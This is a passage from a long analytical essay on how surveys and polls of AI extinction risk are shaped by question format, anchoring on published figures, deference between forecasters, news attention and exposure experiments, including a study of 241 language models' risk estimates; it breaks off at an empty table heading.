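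The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates. They came mostly from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. When asked to answer in percent, the graduates gave median estimates of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

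The institute then surveyed the same group again and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning during one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. This time participants had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
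| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. The same group of people gave both answers, but a government weighing the cost of a safety rule would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

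It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format, because the institute introduced the examples at the same time. Participants were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the examples as a hint that their first answers were too high. Randomly assigning people to four groups, with percentages or "1 in X" and with or without examples, would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

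Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several participants chose the smallest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was less likely than anything else on the list. If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of their belief than 2%.

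People also attach different meanings to the same percentage. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and then put the probability that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%.

Public estimates are therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk. They can still show a trend if the pollster keeps the format and the examples the same, since any bias should then affect every round similarly. Even then, a rise from 2% to 4% may mean only that people now consider the risk "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely".

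Experts and superforecasters also gave their estimates as percentages, and by September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with them. Experts have usually considered the question before, and superforecasters are used to probabilities, so the effect should be smaller for them. But a commenter under the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

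Grace and colleagues argue that technical training may protect AI researchers from such large swings. They add that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk, and so had the most practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates, although these people may have thought about the risk because they were worried.

A better way to choose a format is to test several on events whose probability is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger said that a project led by Pavel Atanasov was doing this, and that in early data from a few hundred people, respondents answered more accurately in some formats than in others.

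### How a published figure becomes an anchor

The institute's examples may have worked partly as anchors. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration of anchoring, in which they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The 55-point gap between two meaningless numbers had produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, about 36% as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

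A published survey result can anchor answers to the next survey. A researcher who could defend anything from 2% to 20% may start from a figure she remembers and adjust it too little. Her answer then goes into the next survey's median, which newspapers report as a new finding.

AI Impacts' respondents could have seen such figures. Grace and colleagues note that their 2023 invitations linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of public attention and which many researchers had already taken. The abstract of their paper on the 2023 results omits the 5% median for extinction but reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance" to an outcome that bad. Someone who read only the abstract could easily remember 10% as the respondents' estimate, although it was only a threshold the authors chose for reporting results.

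Anchoring on the previous median tends to reduce the change between surveys. Suppose the last published median was 5%, and new evidence would lead a typical respondent to say 10%. If she gives the old median 30% of the weight, she answers 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%, and the survey shows a rise of 3.5 percentage points instead of 5. Anchoring raises answers only when the figure respondents have seen is higher than what they would have said without it.

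An anchor can also move the median and the mean in opposite directions. The table shows what happens to the ten invented answers from the first section (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%) if each person sees a figure of 10% and moves their answer 30% of the way towards it.

| Who moves | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 16.2% |
| Everyone | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Only people below 10% | 6.5% | 17.5% |

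In the AI Impacts survey, both the median and the mean rose between 2023 and 2024, so a pull towards the published figure of 10% that affected everyone equally can't be the whole explanation. A pull that affected only people with low estimates would fit both increases, and it is possible because someone who says 80% has probably thought about the question and may ignore a published figure.

Anchoring on published figures will be harder to test for in surveys after September 2026, because few respondents will be new to such figures. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 9 September 2026) reported that millions of people had just learned that AI researchers give odds of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe.

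### Deference and double counting

Taking other people's estimates into account isn't always a bias. A colleague's estimate may reflect experiments or arguments that one hasn't seen, whereas a number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, gives a figure of 10–20% to allow for less worried colleagues, although his own view is over 50%. If those colleagues averaged 5% and he settled on 15%, he would be giving his own view, counted as 50%, a weight of about 22%.

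Surveys rarely ask whether a respondent's estimate takes other people's views into account. If many respondents adjust for their colleagues' opinions, the survey partly measures what researchers think other researchers believe. Asking for one estimate before adjusting for others' views and one after would show how much respondents defer.

Deferring to other people's estimates leads to errors when the same evidence is counted more than once. A researcher might think the risk is 5% and hear three colleagues each say 10%. Using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, makes it easier to work out how far he should change his estimate. His 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and their 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

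Suppose each colleague also started at 5% and moved to 10% after seeing separate evidence. Each colleague's evidence then multiplied their odds by (1/9)/(1/19) = 19/9, or about 2.1. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the risk being real. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the researcher should multiply his own odds by 2.1 for each piece.

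| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Two | 1 to 4.3 | 19% |
| Three | 1 to 2.0 | 33% |

He ends up at 33%, even though nobody told him more than 10%, because each colleague knows only one piece of evidence and he now has all three.

If the colleagues are all repeating one survey, he has heard one report three times and should raise his estimate only to 10%. If his 5% estimate already took that survey into account, their remarks give him no new evidence and he should not change it. The same three remarks can justify an estimate of 5%, 10% or 33%, depending on where the colleagues got their figure.

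The error can spread if he wrongly moves to 33% and says so, because someone else may take his figure as strong new evidence when it is based only on a survey that everyone has read. Asking how he arrived at the figure would prevent this, but published estimates seldom include that information.

According to Karger, an expert in the 2022 tournament based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. That objection is too strong if Ord knows something the expert doesn't, but it is fair if several forecasters cite Ord and the team counts each of them separately.

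### Agreement among language models

AI language models are an extreme case of agreement without independent evidence. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question with no time limit, using its exact wording, and averaged five answers from each model. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

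Newer models' estimates differed less from one another. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. But the newer models' estimates were not reliably higher. If growing evidence of danger had shaped the answers, one might expect them to rise as well as converge.

The models used words such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher" in 18% of their explanations. That share is only a rough guide to copying, because a model may mention experts only to note that they disagree, or repeat a published figure without naming its source. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect training data, including expert polls, and the choices developers made in training the models to behave as intended.

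The match with the 10% median from the 2024 AI Impacts survey is probably a coincidence. AI Impacts published that result in September 2026, after developers had released at least 119 of the 241 models, so those models can't have learned it. They could have learned the 10% figure from many older sources, including Ord's book and the abstract of the paper on the 2023 survey. Ten percent is also a convenient round number.

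Copying one published figure doesn't explain all of Kauk's results. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The more expensive models may assess the arguments differently or have been trained on different texts. Kauk suggests a direct test: train models without the published estimates and see whether they still give about 10%.

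The study shows that 241 similar answers can provide much less evidence than 241 independent ones. Someone who starts with an estimate of 5%, consults three of these models and treats their answers as independent would make the same mistake as the researcher with three colleagues, and would arrive at about 33%.

The similarity between language models' estimates of AI risk doesn't show why people's estimates change. Developers train the models on enormous amounts of largely the same text, while a researcher may have seen one or two published figures and has other reasons for her view. The researchers' answers from 2023 varied so widely that most can't have been copied from a single figure. The models could still influence people later, because anyone who asks a chatbot about AI risk is likely to see a figure near 10% and may take it for a consensus.

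### Tests for copied answers

The most direct test of anchoring is to randomly assign people to see different numbers before they answer. AI Impacts could do this without deceiving anyone, because the 2023 survey produced two true figures for the same question, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One group would see the median, another the mean, a third no number, and a fourth a number labeled as random. If the real figures shifted answers more than the random number did, the difference would measure deference to the published figures.

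Such a test would not need an unusually large sample. If anchoring were as strong as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the answers of the first two groups would differ by about four points (0.36 × 11.2). With 660 people in each group, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the effect would be easy to detect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's work with the public comes close to testing for anchoring on published figures. When the list of examples changed, several participants' answers changed with it. Grace and colleagues describe randomly varying the wording and format of questions for AI researchers, but they don't describe varying which published figures respondents saw.

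Another sign of copying is an unusual number of answers at exactly the published value, but 5%, 10% and 20% are popular answers anyway. A researcher could compare the share of people who answer exactly 10% before and after that figure becomes well known, and check whether the share also rises on other probability questions in the same survey. A cluster at a less common answer, such as 16%, would be stronger evidence of copying. The public data from 2023 are enough to calculate the earlier share, but calculating the later one requires the individual answers from 2024.

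Copying should also make answers less spread out. Kauk tested this on language models and found a clear narrowing. The 2022 tournament partly tests it in people, because participants made private forecasts before they saw anyone else's. According to Karger, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

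Karger cautions that news or good arguments may have caused the fall in the experts' estimates. The institute also gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates, so even the private forecasts may have shared an anchor. A narrower range of estimates is a weak sign of copying, because strong evidence would also bring estimates closer together.

Finally, a survey can ask respondents whether they know the earlier results and which figure they remember. These questions should come after the one about risk, so that they don't remind anyone of the number. People who follow such surveys are probably more worried to begin with, so a higher average among them wouldn't prove anchoring. Comparing people who remember 5% with people who remember 16% would be more informative, although some may misremember the figure as closer to their own view.

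AI Impacts may already have the data for a stronger version of this test. In 2022 it invited a randomly chosen half of the authors from two conferences, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses. Many authors from both halves published again and were invited in 2023. Comparing the 2023 answers of those AI Impacts had invited in 2022 with the answers of those it had not would show whether contact with one survey changes answers to the next. The two groups should have been equally worried at the start because the 2022 invitations were random, but the effect would probably be small, since only 17% of those invited that year took part.

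## Measuring the effect of news attention: opinion polls and exposure experiments

Most people learn about AI risk from the news, where a published figure can anchor their own estimates. Heavy coverage could also raise those estimates even when it includes no figure. This attention effect is easiest to study in the general public, because pollsters have repeated several questions about AI since 2021 and few people have specialist knowledge that could also change their answers.

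### Worry, priority and probability

A person can worry about AI, want governments to treat the risk as a priority and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists a survey by the research firm Public First in which people in Britain put the probability of human extinction from AI at 9%, while about half were very or somewhat worried about it. These answers are consistent, since a 9% chance of everyone dying is a good reason to worry.

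People's worry can also change while their probability estimate stays the same. Someone who has thought for years that extinction is 5% likely may become more concerned after having a child, and someone who has long thought it 50% likely may grow resigned and say they are less concerned.

Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is easy to agree, because the question doesn't ask what should get less attention instead. AI ranks much lower when voters have to choose. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction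 likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also named AI. The other 4% who named AI must have had a different reason, such as jobs.

Support for regulation is another distinct attitude. PauseAI's list includes the Sentience Institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), in which 71% of Americans supported regulation that slows AI development and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People can support both policies without expecting extinction, so a rise in these figures wouldn't show that risk estimates had risen.

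### Trends in the United States

The closest thing to a trend in public views of extinction risk is a repeated poll question about worry. On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reported the two 2025 results.

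| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in 20 months, although AI companies kept releasing more capable models, and then rose by six points in about three months. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for June 2025, which corresponds to a standard error of about two points. If the other small polls were equally precise, the ten-point fall is more than four times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance, while the six-point rise is only about twice its standard error.

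By September 2026, the answers depended heavily on politics. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% that month, while concern among conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure, although the overall change also depends on moderates.

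Several newer polls look like part of this series but use different wording. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Agreeing that something could be a threat is much easier than worrying that it will kill everyone. A chart that treated the two results as one series would show concern rising by 32 points in about seven months.

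Pew Research Center has the longest consistent series, but that series only covers whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

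| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Almost the whole rise happened between the 2022 and 2023 polls. The national figure has been flat since then because a ten-point rise among Democrats offset a ten-point fall among Republicans. Most of that movement came from liberal Democrats, who rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, who fell by 14 points.

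Attention alone would not make one party more worried and the other less. Members of the two parties may have followed different news outlets, or taken their view of the same events from politicians they trust. Pew notes that AI has become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Party loyalty is therefore another possible cause of changes in the public's stated concern, and opposite shifts in the two parties can cancel out in a national average.

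Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years of the series, while concern among younger adults is still rising. Gallup (2026) reports that in the annual Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Fear of extinction and general concern about AI have not moved together. Between 2023 and 2025, Pew's national figure for general concern stayed between 50% and 52%, while YouGov's figure for fear of extinction fell from 46% to 36% and then rose to 43%. Researchers have little other data for tracking changes in the public's risk estimates. Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time.

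### The 53% who thought AI would destroy humanity

News articles often cite a poll in which 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The figure comes from question 54 of a YouGov (2025) survey for Yahoo, dated 27 October 2025. YouGov listed five predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered "very likely", 34% "somewhat likely", 32% "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all".

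The question had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of next year or of centuries from now. It also had no "not sure" option, although 13% had chosen that answer to the previous question, on whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. If 13% had chosen it here too, drawn proportionally from the other answers, the 53% would have been about 46%, less than a majority.

Some answers are hard to reconcile. In the same list, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. Some people may use "somewhat likely" for anything that sounds possible.

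The 53% is also a poor starting point for a trend. In the poll that Jain reports, from May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI likely. In a mid-September poll by Public First for Politico, the figure was 63%. If the three results were put on one chart, fear would appear to have halved in seven months and then more than doubled in under four.

Politico's respondents rated the level of risk. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A person who thinks the chance is 10% could reasonably call it a moderate risk in September and "not very likely" the previous October. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could" destroy humanity, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely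 to. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the 53% and then the 63%, and concludes that "the belief rose on cue". Belief may have risen, but we can't tell from these two polls because they offered respondents different answers.

### How coverage changes answers

Agenda-setting is the tendency of people to regard a subject as important because the news covers it a lot. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw described it in 1972, after studying undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 election campaign. The issues these voters ranked as most important closely matched those the news emphasised. The match could also arise because editors cover what readers already care about, so Shanto Iyengar and colleagues later ran experiments in which they showed people edited television bulletins over several days. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses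 in US defences came to regard defence as a more important problem.

The availability heuristic instead affects how likely an event seems. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people judged that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Tornado deaths make the news and are easy to picture. A month of stories about AI escaping human control could likewise make that outcome seem more likely, even if all the stories describe one incident.

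Agenda-setting should make more people mention AI when a pollster asks about threats or priorities, and availability should raise the probability they give. In Britain, the first happened without clear signs of the second. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports answers to a question asking people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. Support for government contingency plans against AI threats rose from 44% to 64% between February 2022 and mid-2023. Yet the share who thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed at 9–11%.

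AI had therefore become a more prominent threat in people's minds, but they didn't consider extinction any more likely. The last question covers extinction from any cause within the respondent's lifetime, so it could miss a small rise in the risk people saw from AI, or a rise in the risk they expected after their deaths.

### The event-study method

An event study estimates the effect of an event by comparing poll answers from before and after it. To apply this method to news attention, a researcher first needs a measure of news volume that shows when attention rose and when it returned to normal. One such measure is the percentage of each week's articles, across a fixed set of newspapers, that mention both AI and extinction. A percentage is better than a count because newspapers publish more articles in some weeks than in others. The researcher should choose the newspapers and search terms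 before looking at the polls, to avoid picking a peak because it fits the poll results.

The polls before and after the event must use the same question about AI risk. They should also include a comparison question that the news would not affect, such as one about the danger of nuclear war. If the second poll's respondents are more anxious, answers to both questions should rise, and subtracting the change in the comparison question from the change in the AI question removes the shared part. A third poll, taken once coverage has returned to normal, tests whether the effect lasts.

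| Share concerned (invented figures) | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Nuclear war | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| Change for AI minus change for nuclear war | – | 10 − 2 = 8 points | 3 − 1 = 2 points |

The estimated effect falls from eight points at first to two points three months later. With 1,000 people in each poll, the standard error of these estimates is about three points if answers to the two questions are unrelated. The initial effect is probably real, but the true effect after three months could be zero.

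If a change in risk estimates fades after news coverage stops, that suggests attention caused it, because evidence about AI systems would still be valid. Fading isn't proof, since people also forget good evidence. A lasting change doesn't rule out attention either, because coverage may have led people to read about the subject and change their minds for good reasons.

Asking people about other effects of AI can show whether a change in concern is specific to extinction. In YouGov's 2025 polls, concern about AI ending the human race rose by six points between March and June. The shares of people who were very concerned about dependence on technology, loss of creativity, deepfakes and less face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. Subtracting this general rise leaves only about one point specific to extinction. Americans had apparently become more negative about AI as a whole, although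 the comparison is rough because the extinction figure also includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

In the same survey, worry had not increased on every question. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35%, the same as in July 2023, and the share expecting AI to reduce jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% to 31% since August 2024.

### ChatGPT, the open letter and the extinction statement

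The months after ChatGPT's release are the obvious place to use this method. Two public warnings followed the release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May came the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The polls fall between these events as follows:

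| Date | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| Mid-December 2022 | | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter | |
| 3 April 2023 | | YouGov, US: 46% concerned about AI ending the human race |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| Mid-2023 | | YouGov, Britain: 17% name AI as a likely cause of extinction |
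| Early August 2023 | | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit in Britain | |
| 20 November 2023 | | YouGov, US: 43% concerned about AI ending the human race |

ChatGPT's release had no immediate visible effect on general concern. Pew's December 2022 figure, from two weeks after the release, was only one point higher than the previous year's. Many respondents had probably not tried ChatGPT yet. The 14-point rise came over the next eight months, when GPT-4 was released, the letter and the statement were published, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Pew's data don't show how much of the rise each event caused.

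In the British data, AI was the only cause of extinction that more people chose in 2023 than in 2022, so the other causes provide a good comparison. The earlier survey had 1,747 respondents (YouGov, 2022). If the later one was about the same size, the standard error of AI's ten-point rise is about 1.1 points, so chance can't explain it. But the earlier survey was taken in the month Russia invaded Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war may already have been unusually high, which would make nuclear war a less reliable comparison. The surveys were also about 15 months apart, nearly twice as long as the interval between Pew's.

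There is no US poll on extinction from before the open letter, so the 46% concern measured 12 days afterwards could be the result of the letter or the normal level at the time. Two earlier questions in that April poll may also have affected the answers. Concern was down to 43% by November and 36% a year after that. This decline is consistent with the letter and its coverage having raised concern by ten points and the whole increase then fading, but also with the public having been equally worried before the letter and then getting used to chatbots.

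YouGov's other British question from 2023 doesn't settle whether the effect faded. In the middle of the year, 17% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* puts the figure at 18% in November. That could reflect a lasting effect or renewed news attention, because YouGov took the November poll in the week of the AI Safety Summit, when warnings about human survival were back in the news. In September 2026, a new series of warnings prompted another YouGov poll, published as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Polling companies have a commercial reason to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so polls may be missing from the quiet months, when they would be most useful for checking whether the effect faded.

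Widely spaced polls can miss a short effect. Suppose a week of headlines raises concern by 12 points and half of the remaining effect disappears every month. After three months only 1.5 points are left, and after eight months about 0.05 points. A yearly poll would detect the effect only if it happened to be taken soon after the headlines. If effects fade this fast, Pew's 14-point rise, which was still there in 2024, can't be the result of one brief burst of news.

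Model releases also make the effect of news attention hard to measure, because they are both news and evidence. GPT-4 came out eight days before the open letter, which named it. Someone who became more worried that month may have read the letter or heard about GPT-4's exam results. Others could judge the technology by using it. A YouGov survey for Yahoo found that 58% of Americans had used a chatbot by October 2025.

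The extinction statement is a better test of news attention than a model release because it contained no new technical result. But it did tell the public that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders took the risk seriously, which was new information for anyone unaware of it. An event study of the statement would therefore measure the combined effect of attention and deference to experts. Isolating the effect of attention would require an event that draws attention to AI risk without adding to what was already publicly known, such as an anniversary or a popular film about dangerous AI.

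### Readiness to voice existing views

The statement could also have increased the number of public warnings without changing anyone's mind. Signers agreed that the risk should be a priority, but the statement didn't mention a probability, so people with estimates of 1% and 50% could both sign. The Center for AI Safety published it with many names already attached, so no signer had to be the first to speak.

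Suppose ten researchers all privately think the risk is 20%. One will say so whatever the others do, another once one colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher had needed to hear from two colleagues instead of one, only the first would have spoken. Outsiders would then see one worried researcher instead of ten, even though the private estimates are the same.

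Anonymous surveys help to show whether people have changed their minds or are just speaking more openly, because respondents have less to lose by being honest. If the statement had made researchers more worried, their anonymous risk estimates should have risen too. In the AI Impacts survey, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell between summer 2022 and October 2023. So at least some of the new public warnings in 2023 probably came from people who were already worried. However, the survey covers thousands of researchers and can't show whether the few hundred who signed had changed their minds.

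Even in an anonymous survey, people may be reluctant to admit a belief they find embarrassing. Pollsters can get around this with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents four statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four statements plus a fifth, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 30% must agree with the fifth. If only 20% say so when asked directly, about a third of those who hold the belief are hiding it.

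Running the list experiment before and after a public statement would help show whether people had become more worried or just more willing to admit it. If the experiment's estimate stayed at 30% while the share who openly admitted the belief rose from 20% to 27%, only candor would have increased. The method needs large samples because the number of statements people agree with varies a lot. If the standard deviation of that number is one, 1,000 people in each half of the sample give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

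### Experiments on exposure

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of event studies by deciding at random who sees which news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits.

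The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the experiment is better evidence than any of the 2023 polls that coverage can raise concern.

The experiments don't show how much of the trend in public opinion is due to news coverage. Researchers showed participants headlines that many people would scroll past in ordinary life. People who do follow the news see far more coverage, spread over weeks, along with replies from sceptics. Because the experiments measured concern, and only straight after reading, they also can't show what probability people would give or how quickly the effect fades.

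Kestin and Soares did ask about probability, at the Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second. Among the 89 attendees matched across the two polls, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the rise varied with prior knowledge.

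| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

These averages come from few people and coarse answers. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations, so moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counts as 20 points. Nine of the 15 newcomers changed their answers, so the group's mean rise of 12 points means that those nine rose by about 20 points on average, or roughly one answer option. Among the ten experts, two moved down one option and eight did not change. Those two changes produce the whole four-point fall, so the study gives almost no evidence that hearing the arguments makes experts less worried.

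Newcomers began with estimates similar to those of people who knew more, so a lower starting point doesn't explain their larger rise. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only in the second poll. After an hour of unfamiliar arguments, a person who had changed their mind might say they had known only "a little" before, while someone who had heard nothing new might choose "a great deal". That would produce part of the pattern even if prior knowledge had no effect.

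The study had no control group, so people might have changed their answers anyway. Random switching is an unlikely explanation, because 29 people moved up and six moved down, while random changes should go about equally in both directions. Pressure to agree is more plausible. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who believes that AI will kill everyone, and they could guess which answer he hoped for. The poll was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

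The 40 people who answered only the first poll are a smaller problem, because their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise among the 89. Self-selection matters more when generalizing the result to the public, because people who already put the risk at 50% may be unusually open to such arguments or may have less room to move than a typical newspaper reader.

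The Harvard event combined the effect of attention with that of the arguments. A larger experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people to read about an unrelated subject, to see headlines about AI and extinction that contain no arguments, or to hear the full arguments. If the mean estimates afterwards were 20%, 23% and 27%, attention would account for three points and the arguments for another four. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.1 points. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether each effect had lasted.

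## Working out how far capability evidence should move an estimate

Randomised experiments can show that headlines or arguments raise people's estimates, but not how large a rise the evidence justifies. Working that out for a new result about AI requires knowing which part of an estimate the result bears on, and how much more likely the result is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

### Arrival and conditional risk

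The risk of an AI catastrophe by a given date is roughly the chance that highly capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe before that date. This leaves out disasters caused by weaker systems, which matter less when the outcome is more severe.

Suppose a researcher thinks that highly capable AI is 60% likely to arrive by 2050 and 95% likely to arrive eventually. She puts the risk at 10% if it arrives. After a year of impressive results, she raises her estimate for arrival by 2050 to 80%, but she doesn't think the technology is any more dangerous than before.

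| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 60% × 10% = 6% | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Catastrophe at any time | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | 95% × 10% = 9.5% |
| Catastrophe, assuming that highly capable AI arrives | 10% | 10% |

Earlier arrival should therefore raise answers to dated questions and have little or no effect on undated or conditional ones.

News about arrival can raise a dated estimate only so far. Even if the researcher became certain that highly capable AI would arrive by 2050, her estimate would only reach 10%. In general, such news can multiply the estimate by at most one divided by the original chance of arrival, which in her case is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

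This limit helps explain how Joe Carlsmith's risk estimate for 2070 went from 5% to over 10%. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that he had also thought the relevant systems were 65% likely to arrive by then, so his 5% implied a risk of about 8% if they did. Becoming certain that they would arrive would have raised his estimate only to about 8%, so he must also have come to think that such systems would be more dangerous.

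### What the surveys' arrival dates predict

AI Impacts asks researchers when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible. According to Portfolio, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

We can use these dates to work out roughly how much a risk estimate should have risen if only the expected timing of arrival had changed. The table assumes that the chance of arrival is the same every year, so the chance within *n* years is 1 − 0.5^(*n*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to the 50% date. The last two columns assume a conditional risk of 10% throughout.

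| Survey | Years to the 50% date | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
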